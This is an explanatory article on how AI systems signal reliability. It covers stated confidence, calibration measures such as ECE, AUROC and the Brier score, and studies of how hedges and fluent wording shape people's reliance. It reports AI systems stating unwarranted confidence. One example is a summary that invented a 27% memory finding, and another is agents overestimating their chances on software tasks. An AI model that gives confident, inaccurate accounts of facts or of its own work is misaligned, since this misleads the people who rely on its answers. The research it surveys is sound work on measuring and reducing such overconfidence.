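# Communicating how reliable an AI system is: stated confidence, measured reliability and limits of competence

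## Confidence, calibration and appropriate reliance

Anyone who uses an AI system such as a chatbot has to decide whether to act on each answer or check it first. No current system is right every time, so the decision depends on some indication of how reliable the answer is. This can be the wording of the answer, a percentage the system attaches to it, a count of how often the system got similar questions right, or a notice of the tasks it cannot do. Machine learning researchers measure whether these indications are accurate. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, look at how people respond to the indications.

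In April 2026 Sam Illingworth asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to summarise a research paper that Illingworth had written. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. As Illingworth recounts in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), the paper contains no test of memory and no figure of 27%. It describes poetry workshops with two community groups, in Manchester and Bristol, and what the participants' poems revealed about their understanding of environmental change. The summary read like a confident abstract, and Illingworth caught the error only because the paper was familiar. Another reader would have had to check the original, and nothing in the summary suggested a need to do so.

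Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, group a reader's possible responses to an AI system's answer into accepting it, checking it ("Where does it say that?") and challenging it. In their hypothetical example, an assistant answers a question about a deadline by referring to an agency's "official notice". The phrase suggests a source without showing one, whereas a link would let the user look. A precise figure like 27% similarly makes a sentence feel checked, but it is no evidence that anyone checked it.

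### Four meanings of "how sure"

An answer can sound sure simply because it is fluent and has no hedges. Some methods try to measure this impression by assigning scores to phrases such as "I am not very sure". The main weakness of this approach, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), is that the phrasing may reflect a style the model learned rather than its state of knowledge. The scores are also imprecise, since people disagree about what "probably" means. For that reason, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, represent each hedge as a spread of probabilities instead of a single value.

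Stated confidence is the probability or verbal degree of certainty that a model gives for its own answer, such as "80%" or "fairly sure". A user can ask for it on almost any task. But the model generates it the same way it generates other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that answers given with "80%" confidence are correct 80% of the time. Models often state more confidence than their accuracy warrants.

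Underneath the text is a different set of numbers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is the product of these:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)

Long answers get low probabilities almost automatically because the probabilities of their tokens are multiplied together. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.35. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the usual remedy of taking the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens, which brings this example back to 0.9. On multiple-choice questions, the researcher can read the probabilities of the letters A to D at the answer position and rescale them to add up to one. Both methods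 give the probability of particular wording rather than the probability that the claim is true. "Paris" and "It is Paris" make the same claim but share the probability between them, and a misconception that is common in the training text can be a very probable string. Chatbot users normally see none of these numbers.

To measure how often an AI system is right, someone has to grade a set of its answers, because the rate can't be determined from a single answer.

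These quantities can differ from one another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's token probabilities may match its accuracy well while its stated confidence does not, or the reverse, and they ask evaluators to state which signal they tested. The Illingworth summary was wrong but sounded certain. It came with no stated confidence, and its reader could not see the token probabilities.

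### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence p,

P(right | confidence = p) = p

so that of the answers it gives at 80%, 80% are right. This is a property of many answers together, and it leaves open which of them are the wrong ones. It also leaves open why the confidence is low. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense separate uncertainty that lies in the question, because it is ambiguous or has several valid answers, from uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Looking something up can cure a lack of knowledge but not an ambiguous question, and a calibrated "60%" looks the same in both cases.

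Measuring calibration takes two inputs per answer: a confidence c, between 0 and 1, and a grade y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy is the average of y. Overconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy, when the difference is positive. The most common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the N answers into bands by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each band b, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers n_b in its band:

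ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a system answers 100 questions, 60 of them at 90% confidence and 40 at 60%. It gets 45 of the first group and 24 of the second right, so its accuracy is 69%. Its mean confidence is (60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.6) / 100, or 78%, so it is overconfident by 9 percentage points. Accuracy is 75% for the answers given at 90% confidence, a gap of 0.15, and 60% for those given at 60%, a gap of zero. The expected calibration error (ECE), which weights each gap by its share of the answers, is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

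ECE and overconfidence match here only because both bands are overconfident. If 30 of the 40 answers at 60% had been right, the lower band would be underconfident by 15 points while the upper band stayed overconfident by 15. Overall overconfidence would then fall to 3 points, but ECE would rise to 0.15. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures because ECE gives the size of the mismatch without its direction. ECE also depends on the choice of bands. With a single band for all 100 answers, the opposite errors in the altered example would cancel, and ECE would be 0.03.

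A more serious problem is that a system can have a perfect ECE without showing its user which answers to check. If a system gives the same 100 answers but attaches "69%" to every one, they all fall into one band, where confidence and accuracy are both 69%, and the ECE is exactly zero. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) traces this point to DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983. Very accurate systems can get a low ECE this way unintentionally. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. A system that is right 97% of the time and always states 99% has an ECE of 0.02, but its stated confidence doesn't show which answers are the wrong 3%.

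### Discrimination and the Brier score

What the constant "69%" lacks is discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". In plainer terms, it is the chance that a right answer, picked at random, carries higher confidence than a wrong answer picked at random, with ties counting half:

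AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

An AUROC of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means that it doesn't separate them at all. The 69 right and 31 wrong answers in the example make 2,139 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 pairs, and the two are tied in 1,059. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of about 0.58, which is not much better than chance. The way ties are counted matters when a system uses only a few round numbers. The formula printed in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counts only pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, and applied literally it would give 0.34 here.

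The Brier score takes in both properties. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)²

If an answer has probability q of being right and the system states confidence c, the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is (c − q)² + q(1 − q). The stated confidence does not affect q(1 − q), and the first term is smallest when c equals q. Overstating or understating confidence therefore worsens the expected score. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

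Three ways of assigning confidence to the same 100 answers show how the measures differ. In the last row, the system keeps its two groups of answers but states each group's actual success rate.

| Confidence stated | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 78% | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.222 |
| 69% every time | 69% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.214 |
| 75% or 60% | 69% | 0 | 0.58 | 0.209 |

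The constant system does better than the original even on the Brier score. The original's confidence does a little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, but the penalty for stating 90% confidence where accuracy was 75% outweighs that advantage. A better Brier score therefore doesn't prove that a system's confidence is more informative, so it helps to look at AUROC as well.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment, because a system could inflate all its confidences by the same amount without changing its AUROC. Rabanser and colleagues value discrimination because it lets users set a threshold for accepting answers. Which property a user needs depends largely on what they do with the stated confidence. Someone who has time to check 40 of the 100 answers only needs the ranking.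 Checking the 40 with the lower confidence uncovers 16 errors, against about 12 for 40 picked at random. But someone who acts without checking whenever the chance of being right is at least 80% needs the stated confidence to match the actual accuracy. That person acts on the 60 answers with a stated confidence of 90%, and 15 of them are wrong.

Users rarely have either measure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported calibration, though they present this as an illustration and not a full survey. For multiple-choice, mathematics and coding tests, the omission is mostly habit, because the answers are already graded. Calibration is harder to measure for longer texts. If a summary contains nine accurate statements and one fabricated claim, it isn't obvious whether to grade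 the whole summary or each statement, or which of these a single confidence figure should describe.

### Trust, reliance and when reliance is appropriate

Good figures on a system's reliability help only if they change what people do, and it is easy to confuse trusting a system with relying on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour that trust guides but doesn't fully determine. For example, an operator may trust an automatic system but lack the time to switch it on. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adds the opposite case, in which a person has little trust in a system but has to rely on it. A survey that finds high trust among users therefore can't show how they treat the system's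 wrong answers.

Lee and See also speak of calibration, but they mean the match between a person's trust and the machine's real capability. A system's stated confidence can be calibrated while its users' trust is not. Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

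Appropriate reliance on AI advice means accepting an output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. A confident tone tends to encourage acceptance whether the output is right or wrong. Dana Yao and her husband over-relied on ChatGPT in 2025, when they planned a sunset hike up Mount Misen in Japan around its claim that the last ropeway down left at 17:30. *AI is sending people to places that don't exist* reports that the ropeway had already closed, leaving them stuck at the top. A doctor who dismisses an accurate AI diagnosis under-relies on it.

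This is the common definition, though *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that the literature has not settled on one. Raees and Papangelis relay an objection from Schemmer and colleagues that a person may agree with a correct answer only because they already held the same view, which doesn't show that they can tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues therefore look at cases where the person and the AI system initially disagree. They ask how people who start out wrong respond to correct advice, and whether people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. This method works when people commit to an answer before seeing the advice, but someone who asks a chatbot for a ropeway timetable usually has no answer of their own.

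*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) instead judges reliance by whether the advice is better or worse than what the person would have reached alone. An AI system's cost estimate may be wrong but still much closer than the user's own guess. Accepting it would then be over-reliance by the common definition but sensible by this one.

The common definition also depends on outcomes, which the person cannot see when deciding. In the 100-answer example, a user who accepts everything relies appropriately 69 times and over-relies 31 times. A user who accepts the answers at 90% and rejects those at 60% over-relies only 15 times but under-relies 24 times, for a total of 61 appropriate decisions. That is worse if both errors are equally harmful. But the selective user rejects 16 wrong answers along with 24 right ones, so being selective is better if acting on a wrong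 answer is more than one and a half times as harmful as discarding a right one. The system that always states 69% gives its user no way to select like this. Unless they know something about the subject, as Illingworth did, they can only accept everything, reject everything or pick at random.

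## How a confident tone makes people rely on wrong answers

People who know nothing about a subject judge an answer by how it reads. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines interact usually doesn't know the answer, so they can't judge the content and rely instead on how fluent, long and detailed the text is, and whether it contains a "maybe". These features are some guide to what a human speaker knows, because people who don't know a subject well often hesitate or stay vague. But a language model can write a fluent, detailed paragraph about something on which it has no correct information. A reader who judges that paragraph as if a person had written it will be too confident in the answer, accept it and stop looking.

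### What readers infer from fluency and length

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between readers' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence. The study was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). Each of the 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o short trivia questions.

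The researchers took each model's confidence from its token probabilities. For the exam questions, they used the probabilities of the letters A to D. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability of "true". Participants saw only the text, not these numbers. The first 122 participants read the explanations the models wrote by default.

| Model | ECE, model | ECE, readers | AUROC, model | AUROC, readers |
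|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers' AUROC was about 0.6, not much better than the 0.5 of guessing, while the models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78. The token probabilities therefore held useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it. On the exam questions, readers also thought the models were more accurate than they were. For GPT-4o, the readers' calibration error was close to the model's, and the gap was mostly in how well each distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Among people who read GPT-3.5's explanations, those who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not measurably better at judging its answers on that topic.

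The choice of questions may explain part of the overestimate. The researchers selected an even spread of easy and hard questions, and GPT-4o got 63% of them right, compared with 85% of a larger sample. Someone who expected its usual accuracy would therefore look overconfident. But PaLM2 was about as accurate on the selected questions as on the full set (50% and 51%), and its readers had the largest calibration error.

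Another 179 people read explanations that the researchers had varied in stated certainty and length. The explanations began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and each kind came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long version had a median of 115 words and the short one 34, while the shortest, at 9 words, gave only the answer and the degree of certainty. Readers were more confident in an answer when the wording expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the 9-word statements. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people were reading superficially and using length as a cue.

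Outside the laboratory, other influences may be stronger. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had US adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate and analysed the conversations. Perceived credibility was higher when ChatGPT's responses were more detailed, but people's age, familiarity with ChatGPT and acceptance of the scientific consensus mattered more. The link between detail and credibility is a correlation, since Wang did not assign people to more or less detailed responses.

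### Conversational style

A friendly manner has a similar effect. In an experiment reported in *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar found that a conversational style leads people to trust misinformation from a chatbot, even when the information is "ridiculously wrong", according to McVerry's article for Penn State University, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026). The experiment involved 477 adults and health advice, according to the Russian newspaper Век in *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026). The researchers' explanation is that people normally assume a machine lacks human intuition, and a reply that seems tailored to their question weakens this assumption. Giving people a way to verify the answer made them more sceptical.

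It is less clear how many people would use such an option without a prompt. In an experiment by Yazan (2026), participants could use both a chatbot and a web search, but a warm conversational style still made them agree more with the chatbot when it was wrong. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and hardly on the answer. Some checked everything, while others trusted the chatbot by default. Those who consulted further AI sources were more accurate, but those who used a traditional web search were not.

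### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Misplaced confidence in an answer does less harm if people still recognise that they don't know enough to commit to it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether they do. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Only some had access to advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the model's advice was almost always wrong.

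In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, and people with access to it did so 3% of the time. In the other four experiments, participants with no money at stake declined between 17% and 36% of the time without AI, and between 1% and 6% of the time with it. It made little difference whether people had to request the advice or it appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in many search engines.

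The people with AI were also wrong more often and much more confident. Among participants who earned nothing extra for accuracy, 27.5% of answers were correct without AI and 9.2% with it. In one experiment, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, averaging 30 without AI and 76 with it.

Three of the experiments paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Two of the three also reminded these participants of the payment before every question. In the experiment where people had to request the AI's advice, payment reduced requests from 5.3 to 4.5 out of a possible six and raised accuracy from 11% to 16%. Paid participants also declined to answer more often than unpaid ones, but still only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for paid participants without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI advice would weaken the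 effect of payment on declining, but they found no sign of this. Payment made people somewhat more cautious with or without AI. The sums were small, and larger ones might have a stronger effect.

The advice was deliberately wrong, so it can't have reduced "I don't know" responses by filling gaps in people's knowledge. The people with AI gave more answers but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers they would have got right alone. Following it was therefore over-reliance, even if we judge advice by whether it improves on what people would have done without it.

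But the size of the loss in accuracy also depends on the design, so it is weak evidence of how AI affects accuracy in ordinary use. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right may also have had good reason to follow this one. When advice is usually right, following it will usually be better than answering "I don't know", and nobody has yet tested whether people give up "I don't know" to the same degree in that case. The experiments also didn't vary the tone of the advice, so they can't separate the effect of having a fluent answer available from the effect of that answer sounding sure.

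### Does hedging help?

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether people are misled less when an AI hedges its answers. They had 404 online workers in the United States answer eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people can't answer from memory, using any source they liked. A group of 114 worked without AI. The others saw answers that the researchers had adapted from real responses by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

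One group saw the answers without hedges. In a second group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In a third, half opened with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

| Group | Same answer as the system | Correct answers | Confidence in the system (1 to 5) |
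|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | n/a |
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 |

First-person hedges lowered agreement and confidence, and raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but these were too small to rule out chance. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, cite this experiment as showing that hedges reduce acceptance without improving accuracy. That description fits the results for impersonal hedges but not for first-person ones.

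Random hedges probably improved accuracy because they sent people to other sources. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. In an unplanned analysis, Kim and colleagues separated the system's right answers from its wrong ones. First-person hedges raised people's accuracy from 44% to 52% where the system was wrong and lowered it from 92% to 89% where it was right. So people caught more errors, with a fairly small loss of accuracy on the right answers. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy by 15 points on the wrong answers but lowered it by 12 on the right ones, which is closer to doubting all answers equally.

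This trade-off was favourable partly because the system was wrong half the time. If a first-person hedge had the same effects with a system that is right nine times out of ten, people would catch about 8 more errors and reject about 27 more right answers for every 1,000 hedged answers. Hedging everything, or at random, is therefore a poor policy for an accurate system. Even in the experiment, hedges did not remove over-reliance, and the people without AI remained the most accurate.

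People in the first-person group were also less inclined to use the system again than those who saw no hedges (2.9 against 3.3 on a five-point scale), and such preferences for confident answers influence the training of later models. Most participants thought the system hedged because it had trouble answering the question. A few suspected that it hedged to avoid liability or to seem more human, and people who read a hedge that way have less reason to check the answer. Hedging can even increase trust. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) cites an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which people trusted an AI system more when it expressed medium uncertainty.

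### Putting the hedge on the right answers

A hedge is more useful if it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of matching an explanation's wording to the model's internal confidence. They reused the ratings of the 179 people who had read explanations with varied wording, keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to fit, and did not test matched explanations on new participants. For GPT-3.5, the wording fit if it was "not sure" when the model's confidence was at most 0.65, "somewhat sure" between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" above that.

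With this selection, readers' AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.69 for GPT-3.5, from 0.60 to 0.65 for PaLM2 and from 0.59 to 0.69 for GPT-4o. Calibration error also fell for all three. The researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on these same ratings, which inflates the result. The average AUROC across all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5 was 0.65, still above the 0.59 for default explanations. Less formulaic hedges worked about as well in a further experiment with 81 people.

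Matched wording helped readers judge when the model was wrong, but it did not improve their own answers to the exam questions. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of the same cases. Doubt seems to improve decisions mainly when people can consult another source, as participants in the medical experiment could by searching the internet.

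Poelitz and colleagues tested how the placement of hedges affects which of an AI system's answers people accept. In their task, a person describes puzzle pieces to an AI system, which picks and places them out of the person's sight. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges and judged whether the system had picked the intended piece. With the system's usual short message, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements and did no better than chance at telling right from wrong (AUROC 0.50). The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and a hedge to the messages for placements they knew were wrong. With these changes, people accepted only 36% of the wrong placements but still accepted 74% of the right ones.

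In deployment, no one knows in advance which of a system's actions are wrong, so in a more realistic condition the researchers added hedges based on the model's own uncertainty. That uncertainty distinguished right placements from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55). People also deferred to these hedges, and their decisions did not improve. The participants judged recordings and could not ask the system questions, so the results might differ in a live exchange. Still, people seem quite willing to act on a hedge, and it is harder to produce hedges accurate enough to justify doing so.

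### How people read "likely" and "sure"

A hedge, however well placed, has to mean the same thing to readers as to its designer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people relied on answers with different opening words. They relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, and on those that began "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. Small changes of wording had large effects. The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's". It was 84% for both "It's most likely" and "I am sure it's", although "most likely" leaves room for a considerable chance of error. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. Differences of 4 or 8 points therefore mean little, but the 40-point gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is harder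 to dismiss.

These averages also hide disagreement between readers. Rathi and colleagues had three people per language sort a model's expressions into weak, moderate and strong certainty. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the scores were 0.45 in English, 0.37 in Japanese and 0.26 in Mandarin. The raters mostly agreed about which expressions were weak, but disagreed about whether others were moderate or strong. Readers therefore broadly agree on what "I'm not sure" means, but a system that relies on the difference between "likely" and "very confident" will give different people different impressions.

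Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely on plain answers ("The answer is...") even more than on answers that express strong certainty. They also report that models rarely express certainty unless someone asks them to, so the models' default style is the one people rely on most.

The same hedge can also have a different effect in another language. Rathi and colleagues recruited three groups of 45 people, one fluent in English and French, one in English and German, and one in English and Japanese. Participants saw difficult geography questions in both their languages, each with only the opening words of an AI system's answer, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

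Models hedge more in Japanese than in the other languages, but this doesn't necessarily make it the safest. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to include an expression of certainty in its answers, 59% of the expressions it used in Japanese were weak, compared with about 4% in English. But the bilingual participants gave less weight to the Japanese hedges, and relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English.

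The researchers estimated the overall risk by multiplying the reliance rate for strongly worded answers by the share of those answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. Nobody observed these rates directly, since the error rates come from multiple-choice exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. The calculation also assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. The difference in how people treated hedges doesn't depend on this calculation, because it comes from the same people reading both languages. A developer who tested a system's hedges only on English speakers would underestimate how often Japanese speakers act on answers the system marked as doubtful.

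## How far models' stated confidence departs from their accuracy

Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with accuracy for 11 models on six sets of questions, and registered their planned analyses in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers, and 79% of the answers were right, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points. Averaging the paper's results for individual models, weighted by the number of questions, gives lower figures of about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy, but the same gap.

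The models were Claude Haiku 3, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and two sizes of Llama 3.1. On multiple-choice questions, each model gave a probability for every option, and the researchers took the most probable option as its answer. The size of the gap, and even its direction, depended on the questions. These are averages over the 11 models:

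| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 59% | 84% |
| HaluEval | Judging ready-made answers, about half of them false | 52% | 69% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% |
| LifeEval | Estimating a person's age at death | 53% | 61% |
| SciQ | Science trivia | 96% | 91% |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 94% | 82% |

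The models were underconfident on the last two sets, which were easy for nearly all of them. For HaluEval, "accuracy" is the share of the ready-made answers that were true.

Individual models differed even more. On the logic puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 97% of the time, with a stated confidence of 98%. OpenAI's o3 was equally accurate, but its stated confidence was only 82%. The smaller Llama 3.1 was right 34% of the time, with a stated confidence of 89%. On HaluEval, o3's confidence averaged 54%, close to the share of answers that were true, while Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 96%. Even if Sonnet 4 gave every true answer 100%, its confidence in the false ones must have averaged about 91%.

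The logic results cover only 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because the researchers kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form. They also dropped 54 responses that said "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them, but these were too few to change the averages much.

### Questions with a known probability

An ordinary test question is graded only as right or wrong, so a researcher can't tell whether 70% was the correct confidence for a particular answer. A question's difficulty for a model is also hard to judge, because models fail at some things people find easy. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to avoid both problems. It gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model then guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

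US life tables give the actual probability. For a guess of k years and a margin of r years, and a person of sex s who has reached age a, it is

p(k, r | a, s) = Σ S_i × q_i, summed over the ages i from k − r to k + r

where q_i is the probability that someone of that sex who has reached age i dies at that age, and S_i is the probability that someone alive at age a lives to age i:

S_i = (1 − q_a) × (1 − q_a+1) × … × (1 − q_i−1)

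The same tables show how likely the best possible guess is to be right, so every question's difficulty can be expressed as a number. Guessing a man's age at death to within 20 years is easy if he has already reached 80. When the model knows only a person's sex, guessing to within one year is nearly hopeless, and a well-calibrated model would give its guess a very low probability of being right.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the actual probability of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. The chance of being right rose by 82 percentage points between the hardest and the easiest questions, while stated confidence rose by only 46. People also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

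The 11 models guessed almost equally well. Ten of them were right between 53% and 55% of the time, and the best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time on average. The models differed much more in how closely their stated confidence matched their accuracy. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037 for the five reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.150 for the other six, which the researchers call chat models. Stated confidence correlated with the actual probability at 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

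Claude Haiku 3 was the extreme case. It stated 80% confidence on average for guesses that had a 53% chance of being right. Its overconfidence rose almost one for one with the difficulty of the question, as happens when a model states roughly the same confidence for every question. The chat models also gave coarser figures, as 91% of their stated confidences were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for the reasoning models.

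Part of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory, since the life tables are public. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, the researchers found strong signs of memorised values in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. They found almost none in the responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, yet these two still had lower calibration errors (0.040 and 0.063) than every chat model.

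The size of the advantage also depended on the task. On both trivia sets and the reading questions, the average ECE of the two groups differed by less than 0.03. On the logic puzzles, it averaged about 0.19 for the reasoning models and 0.40 for the chat models. But the low ECEs on the puzzles all came from the four models that solved at least 95% of them, and one of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was a chat model. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 count as reasoning models, yet they solved fewer than half of the puzzles and had ECEs of 0.39 and 0.33. On LifeEval, some models adjusted their confidence closely to difficulty when the question made the difficulty plain, as a margin of one year does, but a logic puzzle gives fewer clues about whether the model will get it wrong.

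Because of the hard-easy effect, any single figure for a model's overconfidence depends on the mix of questions. The same model can look overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one. The effect also complicates comparisons over time. A more capable model may well look less overconfident on the same questions only because they are easier for it, and still be overconfident on questions that are hard for it. These 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, and their percentages don't describe later ones such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

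### High confidence on wrong answers

On professional exams, a model's stated confidence can do little to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* reports the confidence of several models on 237 questions, and counts a score of 8 or more as high. GPT-4o gave high confidence to 67 of its 71 wrong answers, Gemini 2.0 Pro to 30 of 32, and DeepSeek V3 to 33 of 35. They also gave high confidence to about 99% of their right answers.

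Low confidence was informative but rare. The three models together gave 13 answers with low confidence, and 8 of them were wrong. A nurse who checked only those 13 would have missed 130 of the 138 errors. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports similar behavior in older models on US medical exam questions. Their typical stated confidence ranged from 90 out of 100 for Llama 3.1 70B to 100 for GPT-3.5, whether the answer was right or wrong.

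### Agents judging their own work

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor. Someone who delegates a task to an agent wants to know how likely it is to complete the whole task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected estimates of this likelihood for 100 tasks chosen at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changing, on average, 107 lines of code across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%.

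A second agent built on the same model made the estimates. It could read the code but not run it. In the first condition, it saw only the task and the existing code. In the second, it saw the first agent's progress after a quarter, half and three quarters of the steps. In the third, it reviewed the finished changes and estimated the probability that they were correct. In the fourth, it did the same review but was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The table shows the average stated probability of success, with AUROC in brackets (0.5 is chance).

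| Time of estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex (solved 35%) | Gemini 3 Pro (solved 22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (solved 27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
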